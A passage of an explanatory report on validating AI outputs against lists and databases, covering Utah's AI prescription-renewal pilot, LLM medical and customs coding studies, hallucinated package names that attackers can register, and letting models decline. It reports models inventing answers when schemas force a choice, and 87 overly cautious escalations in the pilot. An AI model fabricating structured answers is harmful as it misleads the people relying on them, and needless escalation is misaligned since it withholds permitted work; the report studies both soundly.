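| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

Some accounts put physicians' agreement with the AI's renewals at 91% and others at 97%, depending on whether they count a second review. The first physician agreed in 91% of cases. When that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second one reviewed the case. Counting both reviews, at least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

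The lower figure is the better estimate of how often a doctor would approve what the AI approved. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Rechecking the cases that the first physician approved would presumably have overturned some of those approvals.

A larger problem with both figures is that the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know about it either and might also approve the renewal. The state has started an independent review, which could be much more informative if its reviewers also look at the patients' full medical records.

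After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also said that the cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to learn much about rare harms. If nothing goes wrong for n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 250 patients in the first phase, that is 1.2%. A physician also approved every renewal in that phase, so the results don't show how safe the AI would be without that review.

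The third phase will depend much more on the AI. Suppose that both physicians would disagree with 3% of its renewals, as in the first five months. That would be about 30 out of every 1,000 renewals, and a review of 5% to 10% of renewals would find two or three of them. Most of the 30 would probably be harmless, since physicians may disagree with a renewal because they want another test result, not because they think the drug is dangerous. But a rare, serious mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

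The 87 overly cautious escalations are a drawback of having the system stop and refer renewals to a physician. The Office welcomes caution in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it, but Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save physicians' time but could also let through more renewals that should have gone to a physician, so the company should measure both unnecessary escalations and wrongful approvals after each change.

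### The physicians' objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared, or the drug may no longer work. Without reassessment, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

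The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) noted that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the AI had to ask about side effects, interactions, allergies and effectiveness. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch.

The reply defends the first phase well, but the Board's objection applies mostly to what comes after it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, makes this point in its own letter to the state, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that by July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that the pilot's five-member oversight board consists of AI specialists and includes no doctors.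 The state has since set up a joint working group with the Medical Licensing Board.

Other critics asked who is responsible when a renewal harms someone. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear on this and warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved system without a comparable review. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In May, the state proposed deleting that clause.

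### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Critics also pointed out that the AI didn't have access to patients' full medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed this in a May 6 memorandum, which calls a Surescripts record a "fill record" and a full health record a "clinical narrative". The health record may include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and hospital notes. It may show, for example, that a patient on a common type of antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which the patient might not mention to a chatbot.

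Apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how the questions differ. It is on Utah's list.

| Question about a renewal | Where the answer is |
| --- | --- |
| May the AI renew apixaban at all? | The approved list |
| Is this the latest dose on record? | The pharmacy record |
| Does the patient also take aspirin? | Often only the patient knows |
| Has the patient had unusual bruising? | The patient, or a doctor's notes |
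| Are the patient's kidneys working well enough? | A recent blood test |
| Does the patient still need the drug? | A physician's judgment |

Only the first answer is the same for every patient. In terms of the four levels of validity, the list shows that apixaban exists and meets one condition for being eligible. The other conditions depend on the patient, and even complete facts about the patient may not determine whether renewal is correct.

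The memorandum describes three options. Under Option A, the AI could renew a prescription only if it had retrieved the patient's health record or the patient had agreed to a free video visit. Under Option B, Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and patients could decline both if they gave a reason. Option C would change nothing. The Office recommends Option B.

The Office mainly argues that a strict requirement might exclude the people who need the service most, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argues that ordinary renewals often involve little review. Doctors approve refill requests in batches, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's approval. The Office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

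These points are reasonable, but some are weaker than they seem. Doctronic's co-founder attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost, so faster renewals could prevent at most a fraction of those deaths. Even according to the memorandum, a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot treats.

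The Office further argues that health records add little safety because the formulary already excludes the drugs for which they matter most. This is hard to square with the rest of the memorandum, which mentions that kidney tests are relevant for metformin and liver tests for statins. Metformin and several statins are on the list. It also proposes new safeguards for drugs that the list had allowed:

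| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, against blood clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and medical procedures before each refill, and escalate after any "yes"; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, against inflammation | Never renew short tapering courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
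| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

Only the first safeguard changes the list. The others keep the drug on it and add conditions about the patient, some of which software can check as strictly as it checks the list. For example, it can refuse to renew apixaban when there is no recent blood test on file. But Option B lets patients decline to share their health records, so a patient on apixaban who declines would have to supply the test result some other way or see a physician. For these drugs, the proposed safeguards come close to the strict requirement that the Office rejected in Option A.

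## How well do code lists and parts databases work as checks?

A list of valid codes lets software catch every invented code. But in recent tests of medical coding, most errors were real codes that didn't fit the case. Public registries of software packages have a further weakness, because anyone can add an entry, so an existing name may belong to an attacker.

### Producing codes from memory

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as codes, which insurers use for payment and researchers for statistics. In ICD-10-CM, the American version of the international list of diseases, E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications. The list has about 74,000 codes.

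In 2024, Soroush and colleagues gave several models the official descriptions of medical codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best. *AI integration in nephrology* (Abdelgadir, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2024) reports that it produced exactly the right code for 33.9% of descriptions in ICD-10-CM, 45.9% in the older ICD-9-CM and 49.8% in CPT, an American list of billing codes. Many of the models' wrong codes were close in meaning to the right one, but some did not exist. The models did better on common codes and short ones, which suggests that they were recalling codes from their training data. An ordinary database lookup would have found every code, since the descriptions came from the official lists.

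Abdelgadir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 invented kidney cases, and it chose the right code for 99. The cases covered common conditions and each had a single right answer, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do on the rest of the code list. In both rounds of the test, the one case it missed was Bartter syndrome, a rare disorder.

Models can invent codes even when the catalog is in the prompt. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues gave two models 100 reports of brain tumor operations and the German catalog of procedure codes (*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, 2025). They report hallucination rates of 15% for GPT-4o and 7% for CodeMedic, a version of GPT customized for medical coding. One invented code was "5-830.4: Haemostasis with bipolar coagulation". A catalog lookup would catch a code like this.

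The models' most common error, however, was adding a code for repairing the skull when a surgeon described in detail how the bone flap went back into place. A lookup wouldn't catch this error because the code exists, but an insurer's reviewer could challenge it. The hospital might then lose part of its payment and have to pay a fine.

GPT-4o's basic coding was beyond challenge in 78% of cases and CodeMedic's in 89%, compared with 99% for the surgeons and 100% for the hospital's professional coders. But the surgeons often forgot extra codes that would have brought in money. They included everything billable in only 69% of cases, compared with 83% for CodeMedic and 94% for the professional coders.

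### Choosing codes from search results

In the 33-model test of primary-care coding, most models invented almost no codes when search software first found candidates for them to choose from. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The test used 437 phrases in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a real code search engine. For each phrase, the software retrieved between 10 and 200 entries from a thesaurus of 73,563 terms, and the model had to return one code, or an empty answer if nothing fitted.

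The study measures success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct codes, FP the number of incorrect codes, and FN the number of times the model gave no code even though the search results contained a correct one. Suppose a model codes 80 phrases correctly and 15 incorrectly, and leaves 5 blank that it could have coded. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89.

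Of the 33 models, 28 scored above 0.8, and the best, GPT-4.5, reached 0.874. These scores are less impressive given that always taking the first search result scored 0.804. That rule never leaves a blank, so FN is zero, and the formula then implies that the first result was right for about 67% of phrases. By the same formula, a model that scored 0.874 without leaving any blanks would be right about 78% of the time. GPT-4o scored only 0.427 without the search results, so most of the performance evidently came from the search engine.

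The models rarely used the empty answer, even though the prompt offered it. For 16% of phrases, the top ten results contained no right code, and most models picked one anyway. One even chose a code for an unintelligible phrase. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause:

| What happened | Share of wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| The results contained a right code, but the model chose another | 49% |
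| The phrase was too vague for any code, but the model chose one | 35% |
| A right code existed, but the search missed it | 16% |

In about half of these errors, the model chose from a list that had no correct entry, so adding a "none of these" option doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

### From code descriptions to real notes

A model can learn a code list almost perfectly and still be unable to code a patient's record. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on all 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions in ICD-10-CM. GPT-4o mini's rate of exact matches rose from 3% to 97%, but it was tested on the same pairs, so the result mainly measures memorization. Llama models with the same training matched at most 0.01% of the codes for real hospital notes.

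Hou and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama model further, on material that included abbreviations, typing errors and patients with several conditions. On real notes, its top prediction was exactly right 69.2% of the time. It had the right category, meaning the first three characters of the code, 87.2% of the time. They examined 535 wrong codes from 200 notes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
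| Nothing in the note supports the code | 42% | Tobacco dependence, with no mention of smoking |
| The note lacks the evidence that the diagnosis requires | 38% | A heart valve disease, with no ultrasound to confirm it |
| The codes break a coding rule | 12% | Separate codes for high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, which need a combined code |
| The model misread the context | 8% | Past cervical cancer coded as current |

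None of these causes involves an invented code, so checking the codes against the list wouldn't help. Software could catch some of the rule violations, such as two codes entered separately when they need a combined code. The other 88% require somebody to compare the code with the note.

Sometimes even the document doesn't contain the answer. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) had models assign German billing codes to 500 radiology reports. GPT-5's F1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.58 when the prompt included the code definitions and two examples. A 4-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on the hospital's past bills reached 0.70.

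Many of the expected codes were surcharges that followed the hospital's own billing rules, and nothing in the report indicated them. The team removed 150 reports dominated by such rules, along with 163 surcharge codes. On the remaining 350 reports, GPT-5 scored 0.90 and beat the trained model. Much of GPT-5's apparent weakness therefore came from missing information, which the trained model had presumably learned from the old bills. A hospital would probably do better to add the surcharges with ordinary billing software and use the model only for codes that depend on the report's text.

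### A trial with hospital coders

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, tested diagnosis coding during routine work at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. For 13 weeks in late 2024, ten certified coders switched weekly, on a random schedule, between coding by hand and coding with suggestions from one of three models. The coders always made the final decision. The analysis covered 10,688 discharge summaries.

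Coders worked faster with every model than without one. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, although BioMistral was more accurate and the coders rated it highest. The share of summaries the coders processed with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy held up, but the article doesn't compare the accuracy of the final codes with and without AI, so the trial is good evidence about speed but weak evidence about quality. Coders who work faster may also be checking the AI's suggestions less carefully, which only an accuracy comparison could rule out. The coders also knew when they had AI help, and the workload may have varied from week to week.

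The accuracy of the models is clearer. On summaries from the trial period, the best version of BioMistral had a precision of 81% and a recall of 75%, for an F1 of 0.78. For the 50 most common codes, its F1 was 0.92. At a second hospital, where doctors organize their notes differently, the same model's F1 for all codes was 0.64.

The errors that Dai and colleagues describe mostly involve real codes, such as a code for the right injury at the wrong place on the body. The models also missed codes that didn't appear in their training data, which came from 2019 to 2021, such as Z86.16 for a past case of COVID-19. Adding such a code to the hospital's list lets the software accept it but doesn't make the model suggest it. The trial ended early because Taiwan switched to a new version of the code list. A hospital that checks codes automatically would have to switch its list at the same time.

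### Customs codes

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), which more than 200 customs administrations use to determine import duties. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Countries add their own digits after those. Only 5,612 of the million possible six-digit numbers are subheadings, so a random six-digit number is a real code about once in 178 tries.

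*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 632 products from an online marketplace. Experts had determined each product's ten-digit American code. The table gives the percentage of products for which GPT-5 got every digit right up to each level, first on its own and then in the best agent, which could search the web. Both versions received a picture of the product.

| System | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 8 digits | 10 digits |
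| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 82.1 | 70.9 | 60.0 | 41.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 82.1 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 52.4 | 46.8 |

Human experts got 95% right at ten digits. Searching the web hardly helped with the first six digits but helped a lot with the last four, which are specific to the United States and probably easier to look up than to remember. The first six depend more on deciding what the product is. GPT-5 is old by now, and newer models may do better. *ATLAS* (2025), another benchmark, reports similar difficulty. Its best model, which the team had trained on customs rulings, got all ten digits right for 40% of 200 test products.

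A trie can guarantee that a model's answer is a real code, but not that it is the right one. In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) built a trie from the Harmonized System (HS) and trained small models to classify cargo at the port of Busan. The port doesn't have the official codes, so the researchers used answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash as the correct ones. Their best model, based on Gemma 2 9B, always gave a real code, and it matched Gemini's answer for 90.5% of cargo descriptions at two digits, 83.4% at four and 71.6% at six. Gemini also makes mistakes, so these figures don't show exactly how often the model was right.

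Without training, the trie lowered average accuracy at six digits from 14.0% to 11.3%, mostly because the mask allowed only one digit at a time. Llama models usually write several digits as a single token, so the mask blocked the tokens they would normally have used. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 11.3% to 1.5%. Gemma 2 9B, which writes digits one by one, rose from 21.8% to 31.3%. A mask that also accepted valid multi-digit tokens would probably have prevented most of the loss.

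The trained model's probabilities show where a description lacks the information needed to choose the next digit. For cargo described only as "PIRELLI BRAND TYRES", the model assigned at least 99% probability to each of the first four digits, which identify new rubber tires. The probability fell to 33% at the fifth digit, which depends on the type of vehicle. The trie lists the legal options for that digit, but only the shipper knows what the tires are for. Software could keep the first four digits and ask the shipper for the vehicle type.

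### When the tariff's own rules decide

The HS also has written rules for choosing between codes that both seem to fit. A self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens could count as "other articles of plastics" (3926.90) or as self-adhesive plastic film (3919.90). Under these rules, the specific heading takes precedence over the general one.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a system that follows such rules in six fixed steps:

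1. A model extracts the product's material, form and function from the description.
2. Search software finds about 40 possible headings.
3. The model cuts these to about ten, using only the text of the headings.
4. The software loads the official notes for the remaining headings, and the model narrows the list to three. A note that excludes the product can rule out a heading here.
5. The model chooses among the subheadings.
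6. It ranks the final three codes and quotes the notes that support or oppose each one.

On the HSCodeComp products, the system got 75.0% of codes right at four digits and 64.2% at six, slightly better than the GPT-5 agent. Of its 158 errors at four digits, the search had missed the right heading in 35. In another 102, the right heading was still on the list after step 4, but the model chose a different one.

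Zhang and colleagues also questioned the benchmark. Their system and the benchmark differed at six digits on 226 products. A second language model judged each of these, and a customs expert confirmed or overruled each judgment.

| Expert's conclusion | Products |
| --- | --- |
| The rules favor the system's code | 96 |
| The rules favor the benchmark's code | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
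| The description or the benchmark's code is faulty | 13 |

If the 96 and the 13 count as correct, the system's accuracy at six digits rises from 64.2% to 81.5%. The paper gives 85.8%, which doesn't match its own counts. The audit could only raise the score, because nobody reviewed the products on which the system and the benchmark agreed. Its findings are hard to reconcile with a review by Yang and colleagues, in which another expert disagreed with only 2% of a sample of the benchmark's codes. Whichever review is more accurate, the 83 disputed products suggest that choosing the correct code is partly a matter of professional judgment, even with a complete official list and written rules.

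### Parts and signals

A parts database can support stronger checks than a plain code list because it may also record which parts fit together. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer asks a model for a bill of materials (a list of the parts and quantities needed) for repairing pump P-3, which handles solvents.

| Line in the model's list | What the database records | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
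| Seal G-13 | No such part | Caught: it doesn't exist |
| Seal G-20 | Fits pump P-4 only | Caught: it doesn't fit |
| 4 bolts B-8 | Pump P-3 takes 6 | Caught: the number is wrong |
| Motor E-40 | Discontinued; use E-41 | Caught: it isn't eligible |
| Seal G-12 | Fits pump P-3 | Missed: the solvent dissolves it |

Each check depends on a particular field. If the database has only part numbers, software can catch G-13 but not the other errors. To catch the last error, it would need records of which liquids each seal tolerates and which liquids this customer pumps.

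The same reasoning applies to electronic designs, where a database can list each chip's pins and the voltage each pin accepts. A program could then reject a connection to a pin that doesn't exist, or one that puts 5 volts on a pin rated for 3.3, but it couldn't check whether the circuit does what the customer wants.

Vehicle software reads and writes named signals, such as speed or door position. A signal database can give each signal's unit and range and list the programs that may change it. Suppose a model writes code that locks the doors when `speed` exceeds 20. A check against the database can confirm that `speed` exists and that this program may lock the doors. But if the database gives `speed` in meters per second and the engineer meant 20 kilometers per hour, the doors will lock at 72 kilometers per hour. A check on names would miss this error, and a check on units would catch it only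 if the code specifies the unit for 20.

### Software packages that don't exist

Software also has parts, called packages, and researchers have measured how often models invent them. Most programs rely on these ready-made pieces of code, which developers download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against both registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the mentions were of nonexistent packages. In a 2024 study with the same questions, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for the strongest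 open models. The commercial models have improved little. All five models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and none could search a registry while writing. An agent with that ability might avoid most of these errors.

The result depends on careful record-keeping. Earlier versions of the study compared names with package lists from 2025. Checking the live registries in November 2026 lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth, in part because 161 names counted as invented belonged to packages that already existed when the models wrote them. Other names were correct but were not package names. For example, Python programs import the package scikit-image under the name `skimage`. A parts database can cause the same kind of false alarm if the manufacturer and the buyer use different numbers for one part.

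All five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who published a malicious package under one of these names could reach users of all five. Neither registry reviews a new package before publishing it, and registration is free.

### Why existence in a public registry proves little

Trying to install a package with an invented name fails if nobody has registered that name, but once an attacker registers it, the package will pass a check that it exists.

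Churilov found 2,282 package names that didn't exist when the models wrote them. About six months later, somebody had registered 25 of them. A registry lookup at that point would have rejected 98.9% of the invented names, but the 25 it would have passed were the only ones that could have installed anything. At least one of those had contained malware. Most of the others were ordinary published packages whose contents Churilov didn't inspect, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to keep them from attackers.

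The study also accidentally tested whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. A list of names that all the models had invented was public for six months. People registered about 1% of these names, the same share as for names that stayed private. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

Names once used by malware are also a problem. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had removed. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, so a simple lookup would report that they exist, although none of them does what the developer wanted.

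Churilov's rates also leave out cases where a model recommends a lookalike package that already exists, because the study counts the name as real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives an idea of how common this mistake is among coding models that run on a developer's own computer. Its software flagged 179 package recommendations as probable hallucinations, but about half of the names were on PyPI. The most frequent was `pil`, which is easy to confuse with Pillow, a well-known image-editing package. The software assessed the existing packages using their descriptions and other public data, and rated some only slightly more likely to be fake than real. At least one flagged name, `haystack`, belongs to a genuine project that has since moved to a new name. The share of harmful lookalikes is therefore probably lower than half.

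### What an approved list adds

An organization can keep a list of packages its developers may use, much as a hospital keeps a formulary. The list records that somebody in the organization accepted a package, whereas a public registry records only that somebody uploaded it.

| Question | Public registry | Internal approved list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the package exist? | Yes | Yes, if the list is current |
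| Did anyone review it first? | Not on PyPI or npm | Yes, if the organization really reviews packages |
| Which version may developers install? | Any version on offer | The list can name one |
| Does its license suit the company? | The registry may show the license | The reviewer can decide |
| Is it the right package for this task? | Unknown | Unknown |

With a list of approved packages, an attacker gains nothing by registering a package name that models tend to invent, because the software rejects every name the organization hasn't approved. However, developers have to wait for approval when they need a new package, and a model restricted to the list may choose an approved package that does the job badly.

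The list should also record where each package comes from. Companies often write packages for internal use only. According to Churilov, the security researcher Birsan showed in 2021 that an outsider could publish a package with the same name on a public registry, and that installation software might then silently fetch it instead. A check on the name alone would approve the outsider's package. To prevent this, the organization can make its software install approved packages only from its own server and compare each file's digital fingerprint with the one the reviewer recorded.

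## What happens when the records are incomplete, out of date or wrong?

If an organization's records are incomplete, out of date or wrong, software that checks a model's outputs against them will approve some wrong outputs and block some correct ones.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 orders a month through a model that must choose a code from the formulary, and 2% of the orders are for drugs the formulary doesn't list. If the schema gives the model no way to decline, it will pick a wrong but listed code for all 200 of those orders. Looking up the codes won't catch these errors, because every code is on the list. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written the real codes for some of the unlisted drugs, as with AB-875, and the lookup would have caught those.

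Some prompts require this kind of error. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes a prompt that instructs models to fill an unreadable required field with the first value in its enum, unless the schema sets a default. In the hospital's schema, that value would be AB-250. For a free-text field, the same prompt specifies "#", which is easy to recognize as a placeholder.

A related problem occurs in search when a request is too vague to determine every part of an identifier. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WIDE*, call this forced hallucination. In the systems they studied, a user describes a picture and a model writes the picture's identifier, a sequence of nine codes much like a Semantic ID. The later codes tend to cover finer details. A user who types "dog on a beach" hasn't described the sky, but the trie still requires a code at every position, so the model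 fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training data.

This can lower the right picture's rank, because a picture's score is the product of its codes' probabilities. In this invented example, one code describes the scene and another describes the sky.

| Picture | Scene | Sky | Score | Score without the sky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog on a beach, unusual sky | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
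| Dog in a park, ordinary sky | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The picture of the park ranks first because its sky is easier to predict. WIDE avoids this by writing a wildcard wherever the model is more uncertain during a search than it was on average at that position in the training data. A wildcard keeps every branch of the trie open and doesn't change the score. WIDE then ranks the remaining pictures by a mix of code probabilities and embedding similarity, with more weight on similarity when there are more wildcards.

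WIDE did better than GENIUS, the strongest earlier system of this type in the comparison, on 15 of 16 tasks, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. When users searched for news photos, the right one was among the top five results 22.2% of the time with an ordinary trie, 26.7% with wildcards, and 30.2% with both wildcards and the new ranking. A method that compares embeddings without any codes reached 42.6%, so wildcards recover only part of the accuracy lost by using codes. Wildcards also slow the search, and a badly worded query can trigger them unnecessarily.

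Wildcards help when the right item is listed but the request is vague. If a doctor orders drug AB without giving a strength, the hospital's software could keep "AB-" and let a pharmacist choose the rest. Wildcards would not help with the 200 unlisted drugs, because no branch of the trie leads to them.

### Adding a way to decline

To let the model return an empty value, as OpenAI suggests for input that doesn't fit the schema, the field has to allow null, JSON's marker for "no value":

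```
"drug": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["AB-250", "AB-500", "CD-250", "CD-500", null]
}
```

OpenAI's example of an optional field allows null in the type but leaves it out of the enum. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both, so an ordinary validator would reject null there. Including null in both places avoids the conflict.

Staff can't tell from a null why the model gave no answer. The hospital could instead replace the null with two values, "not on the list" and "not stated in the prescription", and send cases with the first value to whoever maintains the formulary and cases with the second to the doctor.

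### Whether models decline when they should

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post. The input gave the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so any description of the reaction was made up. The table shows how often six of the models made one up, in percent.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON without that option |
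| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the fabrication. That fits GPT-5.5 very well, but most of the open-weight models made up reactions almost as often in prose. Adding an option to the schema can't do much for a model that would have invented an answer anyway. Five of these models also ran under constrained decoding with the option available in the mask, and in about 200 trials they never used it in the three fields that described the reaction.

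Haiku's zero is less useful than it looks. The model refused to fill in the form all 40 times and explained why in prose, which a program expecting JSON would treat as a crash. Usman asked the Claude models for JSON but didn't enforce it with a mask. A mask would have blocked Haiku's explanation, and nobody knows what the model would have written instead.

When support tickets had no call transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in 20 of 20 cases, because that field was a required enum. In the text field for a quotation, it wrote that no quote was available. An enum has no room for such a disclaimer, so required enums need an option such as "unknown" more than any other field does. An instruction in the prompt may not be enough. When Usman told GPT-5.5 not to infer sentiment, it still filled in the required field every time, though this test had only ten trials per model.

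The test in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) is closer to choosing from a formulary. Kim and Jung removed the right answer from 1,118 multiple-choice math questions and told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid.

| Model | Right when the answer was listed | Chose a wrong option after its removal | The same, on questions it had always got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
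| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

At Claude Sonnet 5's rate, about 41 of the hospital's 200 unlisted orders would still get a wrong code. The problem may be worse outside math. On a smaller set of general questions, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in math.

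On questions it had always got right, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 32.5% of the time when told to abstain if uncertain, but 9.1% of the time when told to abstain if no listed option was valid. A hospital's prompt should therefore include a warning that the prescribed drug may not be on the list.

Raising the penalty for a wrong choice hardly helped, and the scoring rule may be part of the reason. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining scored 0. If an option has probability p of being right, choosing it pays on average when

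4p − (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 0.2

so a model that gave an option a 25% chance would be following the rules by choosing it. Even the highest penalty tested, 2 points, raises that threshold only to one third. A pharmacy needs a far stricter one.

Declining is also harder when the wrong options are plausible. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), two models that interpret images almost always chose "none of the above" when the other options came from unrelated subjects, but did far worse on harder sets. Most codes on a formulary closely resemble other codes on it. The models that over-selected medical codes in the Brazilian test were also choosing among similar candidates.

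### The cost of declining too often

A model can also decline to answer when the right answer is available. In the same image study, adding "none of the above" to bird questions whose options already included the right answer lowered one model's accuracy from 61.4% to 55.7%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models had declined only because the prompt offered "Unknown". Without that option, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study treats these refusals as a bias, but a hospital would want a person to handle any order with a one-in-three chance of error.

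In at least 94.6% of cases, the reason the models gave for declining, when prompted, was that the question was unanswerable. A deployer should therefore treat a value like "not on the list" as tentative and have software search the list again.

Suppose the hospital's model declines 80% of the 200 unlisted orders and 5% of the 9,800 listed ones. Staff then receive 160 + 490 = 650 orders, about three quarters of them for listed drugs, and 40 wrong codes still get through. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

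If a wrong order costs L on average and a handover to staff costs H, the hospital should hand over an order whenever (1 − p) · L > H, where p is now the probability that the model's code is right. The model's answer should go through only if

p ≥ 1 − H/L

With $5 for a pharmacist's time and $500 for a wrong order, the threshold is 0.99.

Estimating p is hard. Software should use the probabilities from before the mask, because if the list leaves only one legal continuation, masking raises that continuation to 100% however unlikely it was before. The deployer should also compare the unmasked probabilities with results on past requests, including some for unlisted items. This check is needed because a model's confidence can stay high where it performs badly. Amazon's T5 model, for example, remained confident on the prescriptions it handled worst.

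A deployer that rents its model and can't see these probabilities can still hold any order whose code doesn't match the model's free-text reasoning.

### Lists that fall behind their source

If the source data changes after an enum or a trie is built from it, the constraint still allows items that have been removed and blocks items that have been added. The Uber researchers found no invalid stores among millions, but they compared the output with a saved snapshot of the catalog, and a store could have closed after the snapshot was saved.

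If a shop drops r products a day and rebuilds its list every T days, the list contains on average about

r · T / 2

products that no longer exist, plus those dropped while each rebuild is running. With 240 removals a day, that is 120 products for a daily rebuild and 5 for an hourly one. If a rebuild fails and nobody notices, the number keeps growing.

An organization's list of medical codes can go out of date even when everyone knows the date of the change. According to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, 190 codes were added to the American diagnosis list, 30 were deleted and 4 were revised on October 1, 2026. The changes affect only about 0.3% of the list, but some of the codes are common. Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026) warned that there was no grace period and that insurers would start rejecting claims with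 deleted codes immediately. Three new codes that specify a side replaced the usual code for the most common cause of heel pain. If a doctor's note doesn't say which heel hurts, a model limited to the current codes may have to guess.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance program for older people, describes delays in its systems in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026). The new codes applied from October 1, but the implementation date for its contractors was October 5. The code file usually arrives about six weeks before the change, but the installation instructions come later in a separate document, which delays the contractors' own updates. CMS told contractors to review every local claim check that contains a diagnosis or procedure code, and to update and test it as needed.

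The software also has to keep the old list after October 1 and choose between the two lists by the date of discharge. The new codes apply to patients discharged on or after October 1, so a bill written on October 3 for a patient who left on September 30 needs the old list.

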